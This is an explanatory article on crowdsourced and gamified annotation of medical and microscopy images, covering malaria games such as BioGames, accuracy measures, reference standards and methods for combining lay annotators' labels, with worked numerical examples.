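# Crowdsourced and gamified annotation of medical and microscopy images as a substitute for experts

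## What crowd annotation of medical images is and how it is judged

Crowd annotation of medical images means asking many people, most without medical training, to label pictures that a doctor or laboratory scientist would normally read. The pictures include blood smears, retinal photographs, tissue slides, X-rays, scans and photographs of skin lesions. Several people answer the same question about the same picture, and researchers combine their answers into a single crowd label, by majority vote or some other rule. They then compare the crowd label with a specialist's answer or a laboratory result to learn whether lay people could take over part of the specialist's work.

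Here, a lay annotator is a person without professional training in reading the kind of image being annotated, and a specialist is a clinician or scientist whose job includes reading it. Published studies define non-experts differently. In *Crowdsourcing human-based computation for medical image analysis*, a review of 43 studies, Petrović, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2020) count only people with no medical training or experience as non-experts, but some crowds that researchers call non-expert include medical students and doctors.

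### Why labels are scarce

The most familiar use of labelled images is diagnosis, which can be slow. To reliably call a thin blood smear free of malaria, a pathologist must typically check at least 1,000 red blood cells across 100 to 300 fields of view under the microscope, according to *Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games* (Mavandadi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2012). Doctors and researchers also need counts. The number of parasites in a blood sample indicates how severe a malaria infection is, and one such count can take an expert microscopist more than 20 minutes, according to *Crowdsourcing Malaria Parasite Quantification* (Luengo-Oroz, Arranz and Frean, 2012). Cancer researchers count stained cells in tumour tissue for similar reasons.

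Annotations are also used to train machine-learning image classifiers, which usually need a great many labelled examples. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (Ørting, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) covers 57 papers from before July 2018. It attributes medicine's lag behind other fields in automated image analysis partly to the lack of large, well-annotated datasets.

All of this work falls to the same few people. The UK is currently short of 2,300 radiologists, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Our specialties* page. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* reports that the country has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with an average of 12.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2024 the workforce grew by 4.7% while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists'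 *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*. These figures cover one specialty in one wealthy country. Mavandadi and colleagues had in mind poorer places, where a clinic may have no pathologist to consult.

### Origins

Crowd annotation came to medicine from other sciences. Volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project had sorted telescope images of hundreds of thousands of galaxies, and players of the online game Foldit had worked out how proteins fold. The first medical studies appeared around 2012. According to the US National Institutes of Health, its researcher Ronald Summers wanted to observe how people use software that flags possible polyps in CT scans of the colon, but radiologists were too busy to take part, so he recruited lay workers online. *Distributed Human Intelligence for Colonic Polyp Classification in Computer-aided Detection* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues) reported that work in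 March 2012, and *Strategies for Improved Interpretation of Computer-Aided Detections for CT Colonography* (McKenna, Wang and colleagues) continued it in May. Two malaria games came out independently that year: BioGames, by Mavandadi and colleagues, and MalariaSpot, which Luengo-Oroz and colleagues put online on World Malaria Day. In 2013, *Crowdsourcing as a Novel Technique for Retinal Fundus Photography Classification* extended the method to photographs of the retina. By 2018, microscopy made up 28% of the papers that Ørting and colleagues found in their survey, and eye images 14%. Nearly all of the papers reported success, which the survey explains partly by researchers picking tasks that they expect to suit a crowd and by failures being harder to publish.

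### Paid workers, volunteers and players

Most researchers have paid their annotators, and 55% of the 57 papers in that survey used a commercial marketplace for very small jobs, or microtasks. The largest such marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005, generally paid a few cents per task and at one point had more than 500,000 workers, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. A researcher uploads the images with instructions and a price, decides how many workers should see each image, and can admit only workers who have a good approval record or pass a test. Results often arrive within a day. A third of the surveyed papers reported paying ten US cents or less per annotation, and another third did not report the pay.

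Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, as its *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm, so researchers can no longer repeat the experiments conducted there under the same conditions. Rival services remain, but their workers may also use AI to complete tasks. Mint cites a 2023 estimate by researchers in Switzerland that as many as 46% of Mechanical Turk workers did so. Most of the classic image studies predate this problem, but anyone who buys "human" labels today has to account for it.

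Volunteer projects rely on people who give some of their time to help science. Zooniverse is the best-known website for such projects and hosts many of them. The labels cost nothing per image, but the supply is hard to control. Participation drops steeply after the first publicity, and many volunteers label a handful of images and never return. The volunteers are not always laypeople. Ørting and colleagues mention a brain-imaging project whose appeal for volunteers reached only neuroscientists in the organisers' own social network.

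The remaining approach is gamification, which adds points, levels, rankings, feedback or prizes to a labelling task to attract, train and keep annotators. In BioGames, the player "kills" infected blood cells with a syringe and then sweeps up the healthy ones with a single button. MalariaSpot gives the player one minute to click on every parasite in an image, deducts time for wrong clicks and publishes a table of high scores. Right-or-wrong feedback is possible only on images whose answer the researchers already have. BioGames therefore mixed in known-answer items, images with an established label, which made up about a fifth of what each player saw. Games overlap with the other two models, since players may be unpaid volunteers or may compete for money.

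### What annotators do

The simplest task is yes-or-no classification, in which the annotator decides whether an image, or one cell cut out of an image, is diseased. In grading, the annotator places the image on a scale, for example rating a retina as normal, mildly abnormal or severely abnormal, and being off by one grade is a smaller error than being off by two. In counting or locating, the annotator marks every instance of something, such as each parasite in a smear, and can err by missing one or by marking a speck of dirt. In outlining, the annotator draws a boundary. In *Crowdsourcing airway annotations in chest computed tomography images*, for instance, Mechanical Turk workers drew two ellipses on each image, one around the airway's hollow inside and one around its wall, or placed a small circle in the corner if they saw no airway.

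These tasks demand different amounts of medical knowledge. Ørting and colleagues argue that tasks which depend on visible shape, such as outlining, are easier to explain to lay people than diagnosis. So researchers often reword the task, for example by asking which of two lung scans looks more like a third instead of which disease pattern a scan shows. In about 40% of the surveyed papers, the crowd did a different task from the specialists, usually a simplified one. A good score then shows that lay people can do the simplified task, but researchers still have to show that it is a fair substitute for the original. Crowds mostly worked from unannotated images. They checked or corrected existing annotations, some produced by software, in only a handful of the surveyed papers.

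### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a crowd gives yes-or-no labels to 1,000 retinal photographs, of which 100 show disease.

| | Diseased images | Healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd label "diseased" | 90 | 45 |
| Crowd label "healthy" | 10 | 855 |

Suppose a crowd labels 1,000 images, of which 100 are diseased and 900 are healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the crowd labels diseased, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy images that it labels healthy, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Accuracy, the share of all images labeled correctly, is 94.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because labeling every image healthy would score 90%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of "diseased" labels that are correct. Here it is 90 of 135, so a third of the "diseased" labels are wrong even though sensitivity and specificity are both high.

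Sensitivity and specificity should be reported together, because labeling every image diseased yields a sensitivity of 100%. Yet Petrović and colleagues found that only 42% of the studies they reviewed reported sensitivity and 26% reported specificity. Estimates from few images are also imprecise. If a study has 50 diseased images and the crowd finds 45, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%.

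The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well scores rank diseased images above healthy ones. It applies when each image has a score instead of a yes or no. With a crowd, the score can be the share of annotators who answered "diseased". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the diseased image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (all but 0.6 against 0.7), and the AUC is 0.75. A clinic also needs a cut-off score for calling an image diseased, which the AUC does not provide.

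The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If a worker outlines 100 pixels, a specialist outlines 120 and they have 88 in common, the score is 2 × 88 / 220 = 0.8. The same error lowers the score more for small objects. Shifting a square of 10 by 10 pixels sideways by one pixel gives a Dice score of 0.9 against its old position, while the same shift gives 0.75 for a square of 4 by 4. A Dice score for whole livers is therefore hard to compare with one for single cell nuclei.

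Specificity can't be calculated for locating tasks because they have no natural count of "healthy" places, so researchers report precision alongside sensitivity or combine the two into the F1 score. F1 is calculated in the same way as the Dice score, but with objects instead of pixels. If a smear contains 50 parasites and a crowd places 60 marks, 45 of them on real parasites, the sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%, the precision is 45/60, or 75%, and the F1 score is 2 × 45 / (50 + 60), or about 0.82.

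Inter-rater agreement compares annotators with one another, so it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 images, each calls 20 of them diseased, and they give the same answer on 84. If both had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 images, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to any number of annotators and can handle missing answers and graded scales. High agreement does not prove that the answers are right, because annotators can make a shared error, a mistake that most of them make on the same image.

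### Reference standards

All of these measures except agreement require a reference standard, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct. In Ørting and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of the papers took this standard from one expert and about 37% took it from several. The rest used no expert standard or did not report how many experts supplied it.

Having one expert set the reference standard is cheapest, but the standard then reflects that person's habits and mistakes. BioGames relied on a single infectious disease expert for most of its cell labels. *CytoCrowd* (2026), which presents a set of 446 cell images, concedes that its single-expert standard may introduce observer bias and suggests biopsy-verified labels as a possible next step. Reference standards can also contain simple oversights. The answer key for one MalariaSpot image omitted a real parasite, so the game marked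 players who found it as wrong.

Using a panel of experts reduces the influence of any one member's quirks. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists from a team of 17 independently reviewed each chest X-ray study. However, they rated how far they agreed with labels that a language model had extracted from the original reports, so their verdicts were not independent of those labels. A panel's verdict is also less reliable when its members disagree, but researchers seldom check for this. Of 21 surveyed papers that used several experts, three considered how well the experts agreed.

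A laboratory test provides evidence from outside the image. In *Effect of artificial intelligence-aided differentiation of adenomatous and non-adenomatous colorectal polyps*, five radiologists classified polyps on CT scans without knowing the results of the tissue examination. Such a test is the strongest kind of standard for determining what disease a patient has. It is less suited to determining what can be seen in an image, because a biopsy may reveal a disease that left no visible trace on the scan. Biopsy results also exist only for patients whose doctors had a reason to take tissue.

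The choice of standard can change a study's conclusion, as it did in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), where school students read knee X-rays. Some researchers also use expert labels twice, first to remove weak annotators and then to score those who remain. Ørting and colleagues point out that this makes results look too good, since nobody could remove weak annotators this way on images that no expert has labelled.

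### Three meanings of "matches experts"

Papers on crowd annotation often conclude that lay people match experts, and the phrase covers three different findings.

Accuracy can mean agreement with an expert, so that "95% accuracy" means the crowd gave the expert's answer 95% of the time. The expert scores 100% by definition, so the crowd can never score higher, even on images where it is right and the expert is wrong. Agreement also doesn't determine the crowd's true accuracy. Suppose the expert is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no images and the crowd agrees with the expert on 90. The crowd's true accuracy is 100% if the ten disagreements are all on images the expert got wrong, but 80% if they are all on images the expert got right, because the crowd then repeats the expert's ten errors and adds ten of its own.

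Matching experts can mean being as accurate as one expert. To show this, researchers need specialists to take the same test as the crowd, and they need to score both against a standard that comes from neither, such as biopsy results. The result depends heavily on which specialists they recruit, because a crowd may match a group's average accuracy and still be much less accurate than its best member. A finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds when the test has only a few dozen images, because a small test can miss a large gap.

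Matching the accuracy of a panel of specialists is generally the hardest of these to achieve. Pooling several answers cancels some individual errors, for specialists as well as lay people. Comparing 20 pooled lay annotators with one radiologist therefore mixes the effect of pooling with the effect of training. To separate the two effects, researchers have to pool the specialists' answers too and score both groups against something other than that panel's own verdict.

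## How many lay answers are combined into one label

The simplest way to combine annotators' answers is majority vote, which counts everyone equally and takes the most frequent answer. Of the medical papers that Ørting and colleagues surveyed, 23% used majority vote, 16% gave some annotators more weight than others, and 12% took the mean or median of numerical ratings. About two-thirds of the experiments with several annotators per image collected 5 to 25 answers for each image.

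### Majority vote and the jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority vote goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

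Suppose 11 lay annotators look at a blood cell and each independently has a 70% chance of correctly saying whether it is infected. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly k of the 11 are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 11. Adding this up for k = 6 to 11 gives about 92%, so a majority vote can be much more accurate than a single lay annotator.

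The theorem also works in reverse. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right about an image, the same calculation gives the majority a 25% chance, so the crowd does worse than any one of its members. Random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 40% means that something about the image misleads people, perhaps a speck of dirt that looks like a parasite.

### Shared errors

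A real set of images is likely to contain both ordinary and misleading ones. Suppose 80% are ordinary, which each annotator gets right 70% of the time, and 20% are misleading, which each annotator gets right 40% of the time.

| Annotators per image | Majority right on ordinary images | Majority right on misleading images | Majority right on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
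| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 31 | 99% | 13% | 82% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% | 80% |

The majority's accuracy peaks at about 82% with 31 annotators and then falls back towards 80%, because a large crowd almost never gets a misleading image right by luck, as a small crowd sometimes does. A prediction based on the average individual accuracy of 64% alone, assuming independent errors, would be 83% for 11 annotators and over 99% for 101.

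The misleading images produce shared errors, even among annotators who never communicate, because they all look at the same picture and read the same instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and argues that they usually make people's errors correlated. They also limit a crowd's accuracy. As a crowd grows very large, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence leads people toward the right answer, plus half the share in which it leads them toward neither answer. In the example, that limit is 80%.

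Collecting more answers removes scattered individual mistakes but not shared ones. Because high agreement can hide shared errors, finding them requires information from outside the crowd, such as a specialist's check or a laboratory test. Fixing them may require better instructions.

### Giving better annotators more weight

Majority vote wastes information when some annotators are much better than others. A majority vote of about 40 independent annotators who are each right 60% of the time is about as accurate as one annotator who is right 90% of the time. In a small group, weak annotators can outvote an accurate one.

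The remedy is to give each annotator a weight, add up the weights behind each answer, and choose the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse the best possible weights for a yes-or-no question, which Nitzan and Paroush derived in 1982. An annotator who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the natural logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.41. Two annotators at 60% have a combined weight of 0.81, so one at 90% outweighs them both. It takes six annotators at 60% to outweigh that person. An annotator at 50% gets a weight of zero, and one at 40% gets −0.41, so the rule counts that person's "diseased" as weak evidence for "healthy".

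The logarithm is used because each answer multiplies or divides the odds of disease by some factor, and adding or subtracting logarithms does the same thing. Suppose the odds start even. If the 90% annotator says "diseased", the odds are multiplied by 9. If the two 60% annotators say "healthy", each divides the odds by 1.5, or by 2.25 together. The odds are then 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of disease.

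This calculation assumes independent errors, so, like majority vote, it fails when annotators make the same mistakes. It also assumes that diseased and healthy images are equally common. If only one image in ten shows disease, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a single "diseased" answer from the 90% annotator only raises them to even. Researchers can easily correct for this by including the starting odds in the sum.

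A harder problem is that nobody knows the annotators' true accuracy. One way to estimate it is to mix in items with known answers and count how many each person gets right. In Ørting and colleagues' survey, 23% of the papers compared annotators with known answers in some way like this. But an annotator who gets all five of five such items right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which the formula turns into an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich examine a cruder rule for small samples, which uses the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This weight stays finite, but the rule can't take full advantage of a single outstanding annotator. Another common fix adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everybody's record. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, and the formula gives a weight of 1.79.

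Even ten known-answer items give only a rough estimate of a person's accuracy. For someone who gets nine right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from roughly 60% to 98%, and the corresponding weights run from 0.4 to 4.0. The items must also resemble the rest of the images. If most are clear-cut cases, someone who pays attention can score well without being able to read difficult images.

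### The Dawid-Skene model

Known-answer items take up specialist time, which crowd annotation is supposed to save. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without such items. They developed the method with patient records in mind, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

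Their model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible answer for each possible true label. For a yes-or-no question, the matrix contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity and the corresponding error rates. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the matrix distinguishes an annotator who often misses disease from one who often reports disease that isn't there.

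If the matrices were known, one could calculate the probability of each possible true label for an image. One would multiply how common that label is by the probability that each annotator would give the answer they gave, then divide by the sum of these products over all possible labels. If the true labels were known, one could find the matrices by counting. In practice neither is known, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. According to documentation from Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, the E-step estimates the true labels from the current error rates, and the M-step estimates the error rates from the current labels. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) applies one formula whether or not true labels are available. Its experiments count the error rates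 where true labels are available and use Dawid and Skene's estimates elsewhere.

A small example shows one round. Three annotators, A, B and C, label 20 images as diseased (D) or healthy (H).

| Number of images | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | D | D | H | D |
| 3 | D | H | D | D |
| 1 | D | H | H | H |
| 13 | H | H | H | H |

The first guess is the majority label, which makes 6 images diseased and 14 healthy. The M-step compares each annotator's answers with these labels and counts the matches and errors. A said "diseased" for all 6 diseased images and 1 of the 14 healthy ones. B and C each said "diseased" for 3 of the 6 diseased images and none of the healthy ones.

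The E-step then reconsiders the one image where A stood alone.

- If it is diseased: 0.3 (the share of diseased images) × 1 (A says D) × 0.5 (B says H) × 0.5 (C says H) = 0.075.
- If it is healthy: 0.7 × 1/14 × 1 × 1 = 0.05.

The probability of disease is 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.05), or 60%, so the label changes from healthy to diseased. The other labels stay the same. A second round raises the probability to 83% and a third to 93%.

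Log-odds weights would have kept the majority's label here. A agrees with the majority on 19 of 20 images and B and C on 17 each, so A gets a weight of 2.94 and the other two a combined weight of 3.47. But most of B and C's agreement comes from the 13 images that everyone called healthy. They miss half of the diseased images, so their "healthy" answers are weak evidence, and only the confusion matrix accounts for this.

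The example also shows how fragile the method is. The growing certainty about the disputed image is based on only 20 images with no known answers, and A may have made a mistake. More answer categories require more data, because a yes-or-no question has two error rates per annotator and a five-grade scale has 20. A volunteer who labels only a dozen images doesn't provide enough data to estimate 20 rates.

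The model also can't determine from the answers alone whether most annotators are usually right or usually wrong, because the answers would fit equally well if every label and error rate were reversed. Starting from the majority vote leads to the solution in which most annotators are usually right, which is the wrong one if most of them have misunderstood the question. Including a few images with known answers would reveal this. Even when annotators share errors on only some images, they raise one another's estimated accuracy and lower that of anyone who labelled those images correctly, because the algorithm estimates accuracy from agreement.

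### Adding the difficulty of the image

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator has the same error rates on every image of a given class, whether the disease is obvious or barely visible. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, allow images to differ in difficulty. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) treats crowd annotation as an exam without an answer key.

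The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each annotator an ability θ and each image a difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Under the Rasch model, an annotator with ability 1 has a 73% chance of being right on an image of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The two-parameter model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty (θ − β) by a discrimination value for each image, which describes how sharply the image separates good annotators from weak ones. The three-parameter model also gives each image a minimum chance of being labeled correctly by guessing. Researchers have also used the Rasch model to weight paid workers' readings of retinal photographs.

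These formulas make different assumptions about misleading images. The Rasch model allows an annotator's chance of answering correctly to fall below 50%, as it does on a misleading image. GLAD, a model from 2009, multiplies the annotator's ability by a positive number that represents how easy the image is. For an annotator with positive ability, the chance therefore drops to 50% on the hardest possible image but never below that. A guessing floor of 50% has the same effect.

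Even the Rasch model can't identify a misleading image from the answers alone. If 80% of annotators call a diseased image healthy, their answers look the same as those for a fairly easy healthy image. The model can detect difficulty when annotators disagree, or when people who do well elsewhere dissent, but not when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Each parameter added to the model is also harder to estimate. Wullschleger and colleagues compared estimates made with and without the true labels and found that those for annotator ability matched well on five of six datasets. Estimates of image difficulty matched less consistently, and discrimination and guessing were even harder to estimate.

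### How much the choice of rule matters

The complicated rules do best when annotators differ greatly or make lopsided errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates three, five or seven annotators per item, some of them adversarial. Dawid-Skene labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The gain shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. The simulation favours Dawid-Skene because its annotators made independent errors by design. With three answers per item, weighting each annotator by a single reliability score gave exactly the same result as majority vote. One likely reason is that the study scored annotators against a consensus to which each had contributed a third.

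Gains on real crowds are less dependable. The six datasets that Wullschleger and colleagues used contain text, music and ordinary photographs, but no medical images. Item-response models produced the labels with the highest F1 on four of them, but only by small margins. In the dataset closest to a medical task, 20 laypeople told apart animals of similar-looking species, and methods that modelled which species people confuse had a clear advantage. On a set of music clips, majority vote was right 69.7% of the time, while the average annotator was right 73.3%. Votes split easily because each clip had only about four answers spread over ten genres. The annotator average also gives a worker who labelled a few clips the same weight as one who labelled hundreds.

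Large gains seem less likely on medical data. EM barely changed the labels that a crowd gave to breast cancer cells, and majority vote performed best in *CytoCrowd*. In that study, four pathologists, each with over ten years of experience, drew boxes around cells and assigned each cell to one of 34 categories. Majority vote chose the right category 90.3% of the time and Dawid-Skene 89.3%. *CytoCrowd* attributes this to the pathologists' uniformly high reliability, which leaves little for a weighting rule to correct. Dawid-Skene may also have had too little data, because with 34 categories it had to estimate 1,122 separate error rates for each pathologist from only about 3,600 annotations.

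That one-point gap deserves caution because the scores cover only objects that the combined annotations had located correctly, while the pathologists disagreed most about which cells to mark at all. Only 11% of cells were marked by all four pathologists, and 35% were marked by just one. In addition, the senior pathologist set the reference standard by reviewing these same annotations. The result shows that majority vote can be hard to beat among similar experts, but it may not apply to a lay crowd with a few careless members.

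### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

All of these rules normally choose the more probable answer, which treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. They are rarely equally bad in screening, because a false alarm may lead to another test while a miss may delay treatment. If the crowd label comes with a probability, the cut-off can be adjusted for this difference. The best cut-off is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the crowd label should be "diseased" whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%.

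Researchers can require fewer votes than a majority to label an image "diseased". Suppose 11 independent annotators each have a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. Requiring six votes for "diseased" gives the crowd a sensitivity and specificity of about 92%. Requiring only four raises the sensitivity to 99.6% but lowers the specificity to 57%. Changing the cut-off can affect a crowd's results far more than most changes to how votes are weighted, so researchers who compare a crowd with a specialist should report the cut-off.

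### Choosing whom to ask next

Asking the same number of people about every image collects more answers than easy images need. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting answers one at a time and stopping once the label is certain enough. The algorithm first asks the two annotators it ranks highest. It then uses each annotator's estimated accuracy to calculate the probability that the leading answer is right, and asks the next annotator only if that probability is below a chosen threshold. It also updates the accuracy estimates as it goes, so it doesn't need images whose correct labels are already known.

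Suppose the threshold is 90% and every annotator has an estimated accuracy of 80%. If the first two agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, and the algorithm stops. If they disagree, it collects a third answer. A two-to-one vote gives only 80%, so it collects a fourth, and a three-to-one vote would raise the probability to 94%.

In Bary and colleagues' tests, this approach needed up to 50% fewer answers for similar accuracy. On a set of tweets about the weather, for example, the adaptive method reached 88% accuracy with an average of six annotators per tweet, while using a fixed number took 12. No medical experts took part, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Six neural networks labelled images of brain tumour tissue in place of doctors, and Mechanical Turk workers labelled the tweets and a set of music clips. The saving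 is plausible for clinicians too, but nobody has yet shown it with this method.

Stopping early is particularly risky with misleading images. If each annotator has a 40% chance of getting an image right, the first two agree on the wrong answer 36% of the time and on the right one 16% of the time. In either case, the algorithm would assign the same 94% confidence and collect no more answers.

### Combining outlines

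Annotators almost never outline an organ or a cell identically, so researchers can't simply pick the most frequent answer. Pixel-wise voting combines the outlines by keeping each pixel that more than half of the annotators included. Ørting and colleagues describe a study that combined lay workers' outlines of organs in CT scans this way.

Taking a majority vote on each pixel works well when the outlines largely overlap, because one person's mistake at the edge then has little effect. It can fail on small objects. Suppose three people draw squares four pixels wide around the same small nodule, covering columns 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 10. Only columns 4 and 7 get two votes, so the combined outline is two separate strips that nobody drew. If an image contains several objects, researchers must also decide which outlines refer to the same object before they count votes.

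STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation) combines several outlines of the same image without needing a known correct one. It gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be more accurate. Warfield, Zou and Wells published it in 2004 for medical images, and it applies the same idea as Dawid and Skene's model to pixels. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the object, uses those probabilities to estimate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

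The thousands of pixels in a single outline give STAPLE less evidence about an annotator than the same number of independent answers would, because a person who draws one part of the line too far out usually gets the neighbouring pixels wrong too. The specificity estimates also depend on how much background the image includes. If an annotator adds 20 wrong pixels to an object of 100 pixels, their specificity is 99.8% in an image of 10,000 pixels but 80% in a crop of 200. Cropping the image can therefore change the weights even if the drawing stays the same.

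Shared errors also affect outlines. If four workers include a neighbouring blood vessel in their outline of a liver and a fifth correctly leaves it out, pixel-wise voting includes the vessel. STAPLE will probably include it too and assign the fifth worker a lower sensitivity.

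## Malaria parasites found by game players

Players of the two 2012 malaria games had different tasks because microscopists examine blood in two ways. In both methods, a laboratory worker spreads a drop of blood on a glass slide and adds Giemsa stain, which colours the parasites so they stand out under the microscope.

A thin smear is a single layer of blood cells, so the microscopist can see whether a particular red cell contains a parasite and identify the species from the appearance of both. Species affects treatment because *Plasmodium vivax* and *P. ovale* can lie dormant and cause relapses. Patients with either species need an extra drug that is not needed for *P. falciparum*, the dominant species in sub-Saharan Africa.

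A thick smear has many layers of cells, so a microscopist can search much more blood at once. Microscopists use it to find and count parasites, but preparing it destroys the red cells and deforms the parasites, which makes species harder to recognise. *Computer vision for microscopy diagnosis of malaria* (Tek, Dempster and Kale, 2009) puts an expert's detection limit at about 50 parasites per microlitre of blood on thick smears and about ten times that on thin ones.

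At 500 parasites per microlitre, one red cell in 10,000 is infected. Tek and colleagues calculated that a microscopist who looks at 20,000 red cells in a thin smear at this density has an 86.5% chance of finding at least one infected cell.

### BioGames

BioGames used thin smears and showed players one red cell at a time, as a cut-out 50 pixels square. Most of the images came from slides of human red cells cultured with *P. falciparum* in a laboratory, not from patients. An infectious disease expert labelled 7,116 of these cells, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supplied images of another 713. Of the 7,829 cells, 1,721 were infected.

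New players read a short tutorial with example cells, then played a training game of 261 cells, 20 of them infected. They had to repeat this game until they scored above 99%, which allowed at most two mistakes. Calling every cell healthy would have scored only 92%, so players had to learn to spot parasites to pass. In the main game, they labeled successive frames of cells using the syringe and the button for healthy cells. The known-answer cells hidden in each frame determined the score for that frame. All players saw the same cells in the same order.

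In the largest game, each of 20 players went through 9,394 images, made up of 7,045 test cells and 2,349 repeats of 784 cells with known answers. Players took less than an hour on average, or more than two cells per second, which was possible because one click dealt with all the healthy cells left in a frame.

Mavandadi and colleagues combined the answers with a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimator, which chooses the most probable label given everyone's answers. They modelled each player as a noisy communication line that receives the correct label and sometimes passes on the wrong one, and they used the known-answer cells to estimate how often. This amounts to the log-odds weighting described in the previous section. They gave each player a single error rate instead of separate rates for misses and false alarms. The first game had only 103 infected known-answer cells, too few to estimate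 a separate miss rate well, and the simpler model performed better.

| Who labelled the cells | Test cells (infected) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 players | 5,055 (471) | 95.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Software alone | 5,055 (471) | 69.6% | 99.0% | 96.3% |
| Software, plus 27 players for the 459 least certain cells | 5,055 (471) | 89.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 20 players, largest game | 7,045 (1,549) | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

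The best-known claim about BioGames, that players came "within 1.25%" of a trained medical professional, refers to the last row. The crowd's label differed from the reference label on about 86 of the 7,045 cells, or 1.2%. The crowd missed about 34 infected cells and called about 52 healthy cells infected. The figure therefore measures how often the crowd agreed with the reference labels, most of which were one expert's opinion, not how the crowd and a professional compared on the same test. Labeling every cell healthy would have matched the reference on 78% of cells.

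A few months later, the same laboratory examined how far one expert's opinion can be trusted. In *A Mathematical Framework for Combining Decisions of Multiple Experts*, Mavandadi, Feng and colleagues (2012) showed nine malaria diagnosticians 2,888 red cells, each three times in different rotations. The experts could call a cell infected, uninfected or questionable. All nine agreed on 93% of the images that any of them had called uninfected, but on only 12% of those that any had called infected. A majority called 64% of that second group infected, so even when most of the experts saw a parasite, they were unanimous less than one time in five. Some experts also changed their answer when the same cell was shown rotated, the least consistent in roughly 2% of cases. The task was harder than ordinary microscopy because the images were isolated cut-outs that nobody could refocus, but BioGames players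 worked from cut-outs too. Given this disagreement among experts, the same crowd of players might well have scored lower if judged against a different expert.

Only 31 people aged 18 to 40 took part across all the experiments, and Kromhout (2012), in *Game On! UCLA Researchers use Online Crowd-Sourcing to Diagnose Malaria*, describes them as mostly undergraduate volunteers. Later work partly addresses this limitation, making it unlikely that the first result depended on a few bright students. *Crowd-sourced BioGames* (2012) reports a large public experiment, and Feng and Ozcan (2015), in *Online training and educational games for malaria diagnosis*, pooled the diagnoses of 989 untrained players and reached 98.13% of the accuracy of an expert diagnostician, although the comparison was still with a single expert.

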